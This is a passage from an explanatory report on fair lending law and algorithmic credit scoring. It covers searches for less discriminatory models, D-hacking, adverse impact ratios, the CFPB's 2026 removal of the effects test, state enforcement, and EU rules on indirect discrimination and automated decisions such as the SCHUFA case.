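Fair lending teams usually only advise, and the business side decides whether to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. According to one engineer, an executive may decide that an alternative isn't worth its cost, but the company then takes on the whole legal risk of the original model. Business staff also have the final say on how much performance an alternative may lose and still be viable. Risk managers and fair lending staff often argue over this case by case, and one vendor described the question as a major source of frustration.

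Several firms accept no loss in performance. Modellers at some firms measure performance by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest difference, at any cutoff, between the share of repayers and the share of defaulters who score above that cutoff. The score in the worked example has a KS of about 0.49. One interviewee said that some modellers would reject an alternative with a KS of 0.49 if the original model had a KS of 0.50.

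Another interviewee had heard modellers argue that a difference of 0.000001 in AUC is meaningful. In a test on 10,000 loans, 1,000 of which default, the margin of error on an AUC of 0.75 is nearly 0.02 either way. Testing two models on the same loans makes the comparison more precise, but not nearly precise enough to detect a difference of 0.000001.

Some interviewees thought lenders apply a double standard. One asked why a lender that lets a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it should refuse to accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The comparison isn't perfect, since a lender tolerates gradual decline partly because retraining is expensive, whereas it can avoid the loss from switching to an alternative model by keeping the original. But it undermines the claim that losses this small threaten the lender's finances.

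The effect of a percentage tolerance also depends on what the lender measures. In the worked example, suppose an alternative model approves 20 more people from Group B's bottom band and otherwise makes the same decisions. The AIR rises to 0.80. Six of the 20 repay and 14 default, so the share of correct decisions falls from 77.0% to 76.6%. If each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $1,400, profit falls by 1.7%. A firm with a 1% tolerance would accept the alternative if it measured accuracy and reject it if it measured profit.

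Federal agencies have disagreed about how much an alternative may cost. According to Hays and colleagues, the Department of Housing and Urban Development said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some added cost would not rule an alternative out. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes CFPB cases against the car lenders Honda and Toyota over policies that let dealers mark up interest rates. In each case, the CFPB identified three alternatives, all of which would have reduced the lender's interest income. According to the paper, this suggests that regulators may expect lenders to give up some revenue.

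Some interviewees wanted regulators to set a number for how much firms should give up. But uncertainty also let some firms try more ambitious methods, and a set number could become the most that any firm would give up.

### The justification memo

If a lender wants to launch a model despite a disparity, its staff often write a business justification memo for regulators. According to a lawyer in the interview study, the memo describes the model and its variables, reports its performance and the test results, and lists any viable alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. The reasons can include lost profit or common industry practice. One engineer gave the example of a lender explaining that black applicants have lower FICO scores because black borrowers have defaulted more often.

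A good memo lets a regulator check the lender's choice, but it can also take the place of a serious search. An interviewee who had worked as both a regulator and an engineer said that many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search, mainly to satisfy regulators, which is very different from trying to find a better model. A lender that drops one variable at a time, accepts no loss of predictive performance and records that it found nothing may have a complete file even though its search had little chance of finding an alternative.

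The memo's value as evidence therefore depends on details of the search, such as how many models the lender built, how it varied them, and whether it set its tolerance before seeing the results. These details matter even when the search is sincere, because a lender that tries hard to find a model with a small gap can end up with one whose gap was small in testing only by chance.

### Models that look fair only in testing

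*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) defines discrimination hacking, or D-hacking, as choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample when it would not be fair in use. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that happens to be statistically significant. A lender can D-hack on purpose or by accident.

Suppose a lender builds 100 models, all of which would approve 80% of Group A and 70% of Group B in the long run. It tests each one on a different random sample of 500 applicants from each group. The measured gaps vary around the true gap of 10 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. The smallest will typically be about 3 points, and the lender will choose the model that produced it, although that model is no better than the others. On new applicants, its gap will return to about 10 points. In practice the models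 do differ, so part of the improvement is usually real, but the lender can't use the same data to tell how much.

Black, Gillis and Hall demonstrated the problem on mortgage data from Boston. They trained four types of model with software meant to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. The logistic regression had the largest average gap, 20.1%, compared with 9% to 11% for the others. But in one split its gap was 6.7%, the smallest of the four. A lender that looked only at that split would have chosen the model that was worst on average.

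They found a similar problem when the applicants changed. They trained and tested models on data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then applied them to a more rural part of the region. The logistic regression's gap grew from 8.7% to 30.6%. The model with the smallest gap in Suffolk County did not have the smallest gap in the rural area.

The most direct remedy is to test the chosen model on fresh data. The lender sets aside some applications before the search begins and uses them only once, after it has chosen a model. If it then changes the model and tests it on the same applications again, they gradually become part of the search. The lender can also calculate the AIR for new applicants soon after launch. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend averaging results over several splits of the data, reporting a margin of error, and recording every analysis. They also suggest that lenders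 commit to a testing plan in advance, and that regulators test models on data lenders have never seen and replace that data regularly.

A lender can still choose a flattering metric when testing on fresh data. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes reporting only the metrics on which a model looks fair, or changing which protected characteristics the analysis includes until the result is favorable. Writing a testing plan in advance would help prevent both practices.

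### Is it disparate treatment to choose a model by its racial gap?

To compare the gaps of different models, a lender needs to know or estimate applicants' race or sex, and many lenders worry that using this information to change a model is itself disparate treatment. The risk depends on when in the process the lender uses the information.

| Use of protected data | Example | Practice among the firms interviewed |
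|---|---|---|
| As an input to the model | A different score for the same record, depending on race | Ruled out |
| During training only | Adversarial debiasing | Most avoid it, a few use it |
| To choose among finished models | Picking the smallest gap from thousands of candidates | Several are comfortable with it |
| To test one finished model | Calculating the AIR | Standard |

Everyone agrees that the top row is unlawful, so the platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* could not simply add race and sex to its risk model. The dispute is about the two middle rows, where the finished model does not use race and gives applicants with identical records the same answer.

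A bank lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry don't think they can use demographics in building a model, even to reduce discrimination. The argument is that a model chosen for its racial results will deny loans to some people whom the original model would have approved, and will do so because of a decision about race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates did much better than minority candidates. A cautious lawyer could think a lender does the same thing when it discards a model because of its racial gap.

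Black and colleagues disagree with the industry's view, following a 2022 article by the legal scholar Pauline Kim, but do not argue the point themselves. One answer to the comparison with *Ricci* is that the candidates there had already taken the exam, while a lender choosing between models before launch takes nothing away from anyone. If two models are equally accurate, no applicant has a right to the one that happens to favour them. The third step of the disparate impact test also requires comparing the gaps that different policies produce, and it would be odd if the law required lenders to consider an alternative but forbade them to choose it for its smaller gap. Black, Koepke and colleagues go further, arguing that lenders should have a legal duty to search for alternatives, because applicants have neither the data nor the money to do it themselves.

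The argument from the disparate impact test is strong where the test still applies. It is weaker for lenders that need to follow only Regulation B, because the CFPB has removed the test from that regulation. Choosing among equally accurate models is also easier to justify than giving up accuracy, because a lender that accepts more defaults to narrow a racial gap can't say it would have been equally happy with either model.

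No sharp line separates choosing a model from training one. A lender that picks the better of two models has barely used the demographic data. If it compares thousands, learns what reduces the gap, and builds the next thousand accordingly, it is in effect training on race, although no model receives race as an input. One engineer's legal department approved a search of this kind because it used demographic data only to score models after each change.

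### The firewall and its costs

Many lenders deal with the legal risk by separating the staff who build models from those who test them. Only the testers, whom lenders call the second line of defence, can see applicants' estimated race. At some firms, the modellers cannot see the test results either. One engineer said modellers were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it, which led to a long back-and-forth. Another engineer left a firm partly because the fair lending team would not work with the modellers.

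The firewall makes it harder for a modeller to put race into a model, deliberately or not. But it also makes the more effective methods hard to use. Adversarial debiasing needs group data during training, and even a search among finished models needs someone to measure the gap in each one. A modeller who doesn't know which group is affected or how large the gap is can do little more than remove variables and wait for the model to be tested again.

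Some firms have begun to relax the separation. At one, the modellers finish building the best-performing model they can before testing it for disparities themselves. Another gives modellers an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias without showing them anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it. A lawyer there explained that someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information. The limit also makes D-hacking harder, because a modeller with only a few attempts is less likely to find a model that passes by luck.

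## Exposure under United States law

Testing a model, searching for an alternative and writing a justification memo mostly address averages, but many legal claims do not depend on them. An applicant can sue over how the lender treated her individually, and a regulator can object to the reasons given in a refusal letter. A disparate impact claim can be based on a single rule within a process whose overall results look balanced.

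### Claims by individual applicants

A disparate treatment claim does not depend on the lender's approval rate for other members of the applicant's group. The lender that reached an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 1 did so by refusing 100 of the safest applicants in Group B and approving 300 of the riskiest. Each of the 100 refused applicants could point to 700 people in Group A's top band who had the same score and got the loan.

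In *Furnco Construction v. Waters* (1978), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that a racially balanced workforce does not excuse specific acts of discrimination but can be some evidence of the employer's motives. By the same reasoning, a good adverse impact ratio might help a lender a little if the dispute is about why an underwriter rejected an applicant. It would not help if the lender had plainly applied different standards to different groups.

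In automated lending, many individual disputes start when staff intervene, such as by overriding the model, asking some applicants for more documents, or giving some a second look. A lender that calculates its metrics from the model's recommendations will miss these interventions, so it should use the final decisions instead.

A successful claimant under ECOA can recover actual losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and legal costs. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at the lesser of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, so a lender worth $20 million would face at most $200,000. The Fair Housing Act has no such cap.

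### *Connecticut v. Teal* and the bottom line

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is the leading case on whether good overall results excuse a discriminatory step in a selection process. A Connecticut state agency required employees who wanted a permanent promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam, then chose whom to promote from those who passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio of rates |
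|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

Four black employees who had failed the exam sued. The state answered that it had ultimately promoted a larger share of black candidates than white ones, a argument known as the "bottom line" defence. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. It reasoned that employment law protects each person's opportunity to compete for a job, and that promoting other black employees did nothing for the four whom the exam had excluded.

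The state could point to the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Under those guidelines, federal agencies would usually take no action against an employer whose whole selection process had no adverse impact. The Court treated this as a policy about which cases agencies pursue, which did not limit anyone's right to sue.

Justice Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups. He thought it inconsistent to let claimants use group figures for the exam but bar the employer from using group figures for promotions. The objection has some force, but under his view an employer could have kept a useless exam by compensating for it later in promotions.

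In lending, the nearest equivalent to the exam is a knockout rule, which refuses applicants before the model scores them. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with less than two years of credit history. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, the rule removes 100 in Group A and 400 in Group B. The lender then approves 450 people in each group, so its AIR is 1. But 90% of Group A and 60% of Group B get past the rule, a ratio of 0.67. If *Teal* applies, the 400 people in Group B can challenge the rule even though the final approval rates are equal. A lender can look for this problem by calculating the ratio at each stage as well as at the end.

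*Teal* is harder to apply when length of credit history is one of 200 inputs to a score. A short history lowers an applicant's score, but it isn't a pass-fail test, and she may still qualify on other grounds. Congress addressed this problem in employment law with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. The credit statutes have no equivalent clause. A court that followed the same approach for credit would look at the results of the whole model, which would make the AIR directly relevant.

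### Refusal notices

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

Group metrics do not help a lender meet its duty to explain a credit denial, because that duty concerns one person's file. Suppose an applicant loses 12 points for a short credit history, 9 for high card balances and 2 for a late payment, and misses the cutoff by 10. The notice should name the credit history and the card balances. If the lender's software prints "insufficient income" because that is the closest item on a standard list, the notice is wrong, even if the lender's adverse impact ratio is 1.

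The principal reasons are harder to identify in more complex models, because different methods of dividing a score among its inputs can rank the inputs differently. In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB told lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse vague reasons, and that they may tick an item on the bureau's sample form only if it reflects the real reason.

The CFPB can easily withdraw guidance like this, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. Lenders should therefore rely on the statute, the regulation and its official commentary, which impose the notice duty even if the circulars are withdrawn. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed disparate impact from the regulation but did not change the notice requirements.

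### A named practice and an alternative

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. But it required claimants who rely on a statistical gap to identify a policy of the defendant's that caused it, so that defendants are not liable for the gap alone.

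An AIR does not show which policy caused a disparity. If the lender in the worked example approved only its top band, the ratio would be 0.43, and the cause could be the score, one variable in it, the cutoff, or how the lender attracts applicants. A claimant might challenge the cutoff and propose also approving the middle band, which would raise the ratio to 0.78. The lender would answer that 40% of people in the middle band default. The court would then have to decide whether the lender could bear those losses, which depends on prices and costs that the ratio does not include.

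An adverse impact ratio of 0.95 makes a claim against the whole model unlikely to succeed, but it does not show that each rule is necessary or that the lender considered other ways of achieving its purpose. The lender needs records of its search for less discriminatory alternatives to show that.

### The CFPB's reasoning

For almost fifty years Regulation B allowed disparate impact claims under the "effects test". A CFPB rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July deleted the test and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for it. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal without changes.

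The CFPB's main argument concerns the wording of the statute. When the Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into the regulation in the 1970s, it relied on congressional committee reports, and the CFPB says the Federal Reserve never asked whether the Act's own words supported the test. Since then, the Supreme Court has examined discrimination statutes one by one for words about the effects of an action. Title VII, the employment law in *Griggs*, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race.

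The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has one provision that refers to the effects of an employer's actions and one that does not. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims only under the first. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other protected characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) compares this wording to the provision that does not refer to effects.

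Another part of *Inclusive Communities* poses a problem for the CFPB. Like ECOA, the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgages forbids lenders to discriminate because of race and other characteristics and does not mention effects. The Court held that disparate impact claims are available under that section too. The CFPB answers that the section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. It finds no such exemption in ECOA. This is a reasonable distinction, although the bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it first passed the section.

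The CFPB also argues that the effects test works against the purpose of the Act because, to avoid a gap, lenders may consider race or sex when they design policies. It is concerned that this amounts to racial balancing, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection may forbid. It adds that the test may burden developers of AI models that could expand access to credit.

Some commenters replied that a fairer policy for one group need not harm another, because applicants do not compete for a fixed number of loans. That holds for a lender that approves everyone above a cutoff. It is less convincing for a lender that ranks applicants and lends until its money runs out, because each extra approval for one group then means one fewer for someone else.

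### The critics' reply and the two lawsuits

On 27 May 2026 four organisations sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, D.C. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that "on the basis of" is language about effects, because the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs* to describe the barriers employers must remove. Congress passed ECOA three years after *Griggs*, and a 1976 Senate report cites the case as a guide to applying the Act. In 1995 and 1997 Congress considered bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, but passed neither.

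The CFPB had already rejected most of these points in the rule. It noted that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, and said that courts can't infer much from bills that Congress did not pass. Commenters had also cited a clause that makes the size of punitive damages depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau answered that the clause may refer to degrees of intention, from recklessness to deliberate purpose.

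Few appeals courts have examined whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. According to the CFPB, two have found that it does, with little discussion of the text, though another court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more assumed it without deciding. The critics have the stronger argument about what Congress intended in 1976, while the CFPB has the stronger argument about the statute's wording. The current Supreme Court gives most weight to wording, which favors the bureau's reading, but it has also found disparate impact liability in the similarly worded mortgage section of the Fair Housing Act, so the outcome is uncertain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, also calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

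The National Fair Housing Alliance and the other plaintiffs also attack how the CFPB made the rule. They say that the agency allowed only 32 days for comments, including Thanksgiving, skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses, and assumed benefits without evidence. They add that Russell Vought, the agency's acting director, has no lawful authority to run it. If a court struck the rule down on one of these grounds, the old text would come back, and what ECOA means would remain unsettled.

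Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair lending analysis to lenders and say they have already lost work as clients restructure in response to the rule. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their claim is some evidence that lenders are testing less.

The second suit was filed on 29 October in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer names the plaintiffs as the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations. They challenge the same three changes as the first suit. The rule removed the effects test, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricted special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to groups that would otherwise struggle to get it. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

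### What remains of ECOA

The new regulation still prohibits disparate treatment, including the use of proxies. Under the official commentary, neutral criteria break the law only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A variable that stands in for race by accident would fall outside this definition, as would the combination that apparently revealed gender in the German Credit experiment. Such a variable might fall within the definition if the lender discovered this effect and kept using the variable for that reason.

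Commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying that the answer would be too detailed for a regulation. Lenders also asked it to state that a statistical gap alone can't prove disparate treatment, but it left that question to the courts. As far as the new text goes, estimating race for testing remains lawful, but lenders have no official assurance of this.

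The change does not prevent private suits. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of the statute it administers, so an applicant can still argue that ECOA covers disparate impact. The lender would probably invoke the clause in the Act that protects anyone who relied in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. That defence is much weaker for decisions made before 21 July 2026, because the regulation included the effects test until then. Applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, so someone refused credit on 1 June 2026 could sue until June 2031.

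The Federal Reserve, not the CFPB, writes the ECOA regulation for most car dealers that arrange credit for their customers. The CFPB's rule did not amend the Federal Reserve's version.

The narrower ban on discouragement reduces exposure over marketing. The old commentary applied to "acts or practices" that might put people off applying. According to Rouzer, the ban had stopped lenders from deliberately avoiding black neighbourhoods when they placed branches or advertised. The ban now covers only spoken or written words and images that show an intention to discriminate. A lender may also direct encouraging messages at one group without this counting as discouraging others. An algorithm that shows offers mainly to one group is therefore less likely than before to break this part of the regulation.

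### Mortgages and the Fair Housing Act

Lenders can still be liable under federal law for disparate impact in mortgages and other housing-related credit. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing such claims interprets the Fair Housing Act itself, so no agency can undo it by changing a regulation. A mortgage lender that stopped testing for disparate impact because of the CFPB's rule would still be exposed under that Act.

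In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the Fair Housing Act, proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact regulation. Since 2013 that regulation has set out a version of the three-step test, including who has to prove what. HUD tried to narrow it in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the change before it took effect, and HUD reinstated the earlier version in 2023. HUD (2026) argues that the regulation is unnecessary because courts now interpret the statute for themselves, and that removing it would not change anyone's rights or obligations.

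The department is correct that the right to sue would survive withdrawal of the regulation, but each court would then apply its own version of the test, and a national lender might face different burdens of proof in different places. The repeal does not seem to be final, since the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Reconstructing Opportunity* (2026), a list of policy demands for the next Congress, still describes it as a proposal.

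Federal enforcement has weakened even where the law has not. According to the same document, HUD has halved its fair housing enforcement staff and the CFPB has taken no action to enforce fair lending laws. It also says that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many lenders that are not banks, has stopped using its power over unfair practices and is pressing states not to protect their residents. The National Fair Housing Alliance is a campaigning organisation and is suing the CFPB, so its account is partisan. If it is broadly correct, a mortgage lender's immediate risk comes more from private plaintiffs and the states than from federal agencies. Private plaintiffs have two years to sue under the Fair Housing Act.

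### State law

States can forbid disparate impact in lending under their own laws, regardless of how ECOA is interpreted, and some have become more active as the federal agencies have withdrawn. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued joint civil rights guidance covering lending, housing, employment, education and health care. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), the attorneys general affirm in the guidance that federal and state protections remain enforceable and that they will continue to enforce them. Such guidance does not create new duties, but lenders can use it to see where to expect investigations.

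A state can sue a national bank to enforce the state's fair lending law, even though a federal agency supervises the bank. The Supreme Court held this in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), which began when New York's attorney general asked national banks for data on racial gaps in their mortgages. A state can't inspect a bank's books as a federal examiner does, so it needs some evidence before it goes to court.

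Massachusetts has already applied disparate impact to an algorithm. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its underwriting broke consumer protection and fair lending laws. The state alleged that Earnest's model put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. It also objected to a knockout rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires the company to set up a system for testing and governing its models.

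The settlement shows how a state may frame a case, although it is not a court ruling and does not establish that the law forbids the variable. The attorney general named specific practices, as a disparate impact claim requires, rather than simply objecting to a low AIR. The cohort default rate is an attractive target because it concerns other people's behaviour. Two graduates with the same income, debts and payment record can get different scores because their classmates defaulted at different rates.

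As in the redlining example, an auditor who controlled for the college's rate would find no gap between students from colleges with the same rate. Earnest would have had to argue in its defence that the rate helps predict an applicant's own risk even after accounting for her income and credit record.

California treats mortgages and other loans differently. Its housing discrimination statute covers housing finance and allows claims based on discriminatory effects. The Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers businesses generally, usually requires proof of intentional discrimination, so an unsecured personal loan is harder to challenge based on a gap between groups.

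New Jersey has gone furthest in codifying disparate-impact doctrine. Its rules, which implement the state's Law Against Discrimination, have applied since December 2025 and cover lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to challenge them on 3 September 2026, arguing that they push lenders towards race-based decisions because the surest way to avoid a claim is to equalise outcomes across racial groups.

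The CFPB's constitutional concern is that lenders will take race into account to avoid liability, but the evidence for this is thin. Opponents of the federal rule pointed out that the bureau gave no examples of lenders doing so. Many lenders also keep demographic data from the people who build their models, which is evidence against the concern. Still, lenders adopted that practice under the old federal regulation, and a lender facing New Jersey's rules and a hostile federal government might behave differently.

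### Exposure on both sides

A lender with a large gap can face liability for ignoring it or for closing it the wrong way. Suppose the lender in the worked example keeps its AIR of 0.78. If it makes mortgages, an applicant anywhere in the country can sue under the Fair Housing Act. If it makes personal loans in New Jersey, the state or an applicant can bring a claim under state law. In either case, the claimant would need to identify a practice that causes the gap.

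If the lender instead closes the gap by approving 200 people from Group B's bottom band, each of the 100 people it still refuses in Group A's bottom band can claim disparate treatment under ECOA. State discrimination laws generally forbid disparate treatment too. The claim would be easy to prove because the lender's records would show that it applied a different standard to each group.

Special purpose credit programmes gave lenders an approved way to favour a disadvantaged group openly. A programme could require participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex if the lender had a written plan showing that these people would otherwise be refused credit or get worse terms. Since July 2026, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. The National Fair Housing Alliance accuses HUD of threatening lenders and local governments that serve disadvantaged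 borrowers, and wants Congress to stop the administration from punishing those that have run lawful programmes.

Changes that apply to all applicants are safer. A lender can drop a knockout rule that does not predict default, add rent records, or choose between equally accurate models. These changes still carry some risk because the new commentary refers to criteria designed with the intention of *advantaging* people as well as disadvantaging them. A claimant or the federal government could argue that a lender picked a variable because it correlates with race and helps one group. The lender's best defense is evidence that the variable predicts repayment among applicants of every group and would have been worth using even if there had been no gap between groups. A lender cannot use that defense if the change loses money and the only recorded reason for it is a better AIR. Choosing a model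 by its gap, which is legally disputed, is therefore riskier for lenders than it was before the rule.

A lender that does not measure the gap between groups is still exposed, because a claimant can obtain the loan files in a lawsuit and calculate the same ratio, and the lender will have no record of having looked for alternatives. But measuring the gap creates evidence. Congress made some self-tests privileged in 1996 to encourage lenders to find and correct problems, but Regulation B limits the privilege to tests that produce new information, such as sending trained people to pose as borrowers. A statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify. A lender that calculates an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.6 and does nothing may have to hand that figure to the other side, which is worse for its defence than never having calculated it. Some lenders do part of this work through outside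 lawyers in the hope of keeping it confidential, which may protect the lawyers' advice but does not protect the loan data.

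## Exposure under European and British law

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an applicant can still challenge a neutral lending rule because of its effect on a protected group. European law calls this indirect discrimination. Applicants also have rights over automated decisions, such as the right to an explanation or a human review, even if the lender treats every group equally.

### Indirect discrimination without a threshold

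Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a "particular disadvantage" and the person applying it cannot justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. As with disparate impact, the claimant does not have to prove an intention to discriminate. Once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must disprove or justify it.

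EU directives forbid indirect discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in services, including credit. In 2008 the European Commission proposed a similar directive covering religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. *The Latest Equality and Anti Discrimination Legal Developments Implications for Credit Scoring* (Andreeva, 2023) still listed it as a proposal. Many member states cover these grounds in their own laws, so a lender's exposure differs between countries.

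Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed how European courts decide whether a disadvantage is large enough to suggest discrimination. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) mostly uses phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more", and rarely gives a number. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. The rule was met by 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women, a ratio of 0.89, and the CJEU did not consider the difference large enough. The gap looks larger when comparing those who did not qualify, 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men. The CJEU added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time.

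Wachter and colleagues think the courts have good reasons to avoid a fixed threshold. The directives cover very different harms, and national courts have to apply them to local circumstances. An adviser to the CJEU also warned of a "battle of numbers", which would favour whichever side could produce better statistics. Statistics on ethnicity or disability often don't exist, so requiring them would leave some victims without a claim. Courts therefore also accept common sense and circumstantial evidence. In one German case, the CJEU found without statistics that preferring job applicants who had done military service would disadvantage women, because only men had to serve.

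A European lender cannot treat an adverse impact ratio of 0.8 as a safe level, and a lower ratio does not prove a breach. It may also be unclear which groups to compare. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a borrower complained that a Danish car lender wanted extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU. The CJEU held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, so the claimant had to show a disadvantage to a specific ethnic group. Wachter and colleagues object that a court looking for one disadvantaged group will miss a rule that favours the majority and spreads the harm over many minorities.

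### Conditional demographic disparity

When European courts do use statistics, they often look at the composition of the group that loses out. Let D be the protected group's share of the people whom a rule disadvantages, and A its share of the people who benefit. Wachter and colleagues identify two tests in the case law:

- Demographic disparity: D > A
- Negative dominance: D > 50% > A

Negative dominance works tolerably well for women, who are about half the population, but it gives minorities little protection. In the worked example, Group B accounts for 300 of the 400 refusals (75%) and 700 of the 1,600 approvals (44%), so the lender fails both tests. If Group B had only 100 applicants and the lender still refused 30% of them, Group B would account for 30 of 130 refusals (23%) and 70 of 970 approvals (7%), and the lender would pass the negative dominance test.

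Wachter and colleagues recommend conditional demographic disparity (CDD), which compares D with A among people who share a relevant attribute, such as loan type. CDD is closely related to conditional statistical parity because, among these people, D equals A exactly when both groups have the same approval rate. Wachter and colleagues propose that lenders report the size of the disparity and let the judge decide whether it is acceptable.

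The lender whose combined figures hid gaps in both its car loans and its personal loans provides a useful test of the method.

| | Group B's share of approvals (A) | Group B's share of refusals (D) | D − A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 560 of 740 (75.7%) | 240 of 260 (92.3%) | +17 |
| Personal loans | 60 of 460 (13.0%) | 140 of 540 (25.9%) | +13 |
| Both, ignoring product | 620 of 1,200 (51.7%) | 380 of 800 (47.5%) | −4 |
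| Both, conditional on product | 44.4% | 59.1% | +15 |

Each product has the same number of applicants, so the last row is the simple average of the first two. Group B seems to do slightly better than Group A without conditioning, but does clearly worse with it.

Conditioning can also make a disparity disappear. Wachter and colleagues recalculate the disparity in admissions to six departments at the University of California, Berkeley. Women were 32% of the applicants admitted and 46% of those rejected. After conditioning on department, they were 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, because more women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

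The result depends on which attribute the analyst conditions on. The lender that refused everyone from one postcode would show no disparity if the analyst conditioned on postcode. Wachter and colleagues leave this choice and the choice of threshold to the courts. The gap between D and A also shrinks when the protected group is small. If a lender approves 90% of 99,000 majority applicants and 45% of 1,000 minority applicants, the minority accounts for 0.5% of approvals (A) and 5.3% of refusals (D). The lender approves minority applicants at half the majority rate, yet the gap is under five points, so it would be sensible to report approval rates as well.

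Like statistical parity, conditional demographic disparity does not use repayment data, so it cannot show whether a disparity reflects a real difference in risk. The lender would have to argue that it does as part of its justification.

### SCHUFA and the right to a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects individuals rather than groups. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

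SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to meet payment commitments. It places each person in a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that members of the group will behave alike. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, on the basis of negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some allegedly incorrect entries. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

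In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused applicants with an insufficient score. The CJEU was concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, because SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would have no duty to explain it, and the bank could not do so because it generally did not know how the score was calculated.

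An agency or lender in this position may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must generally be able to obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the result. National laws that authorise such scoring must also require sound statistical methods, the correction of errors and measures against discriminatory effects.

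A group metric is relevant only to the last of these safeguards. Even if SCHUFA's scores had led lenders to approve women and men equally often, OQ's complaint about incorrect data would have been just as strong, and someone would still have had to look at her file and correct any mistakes. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these rights.

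### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

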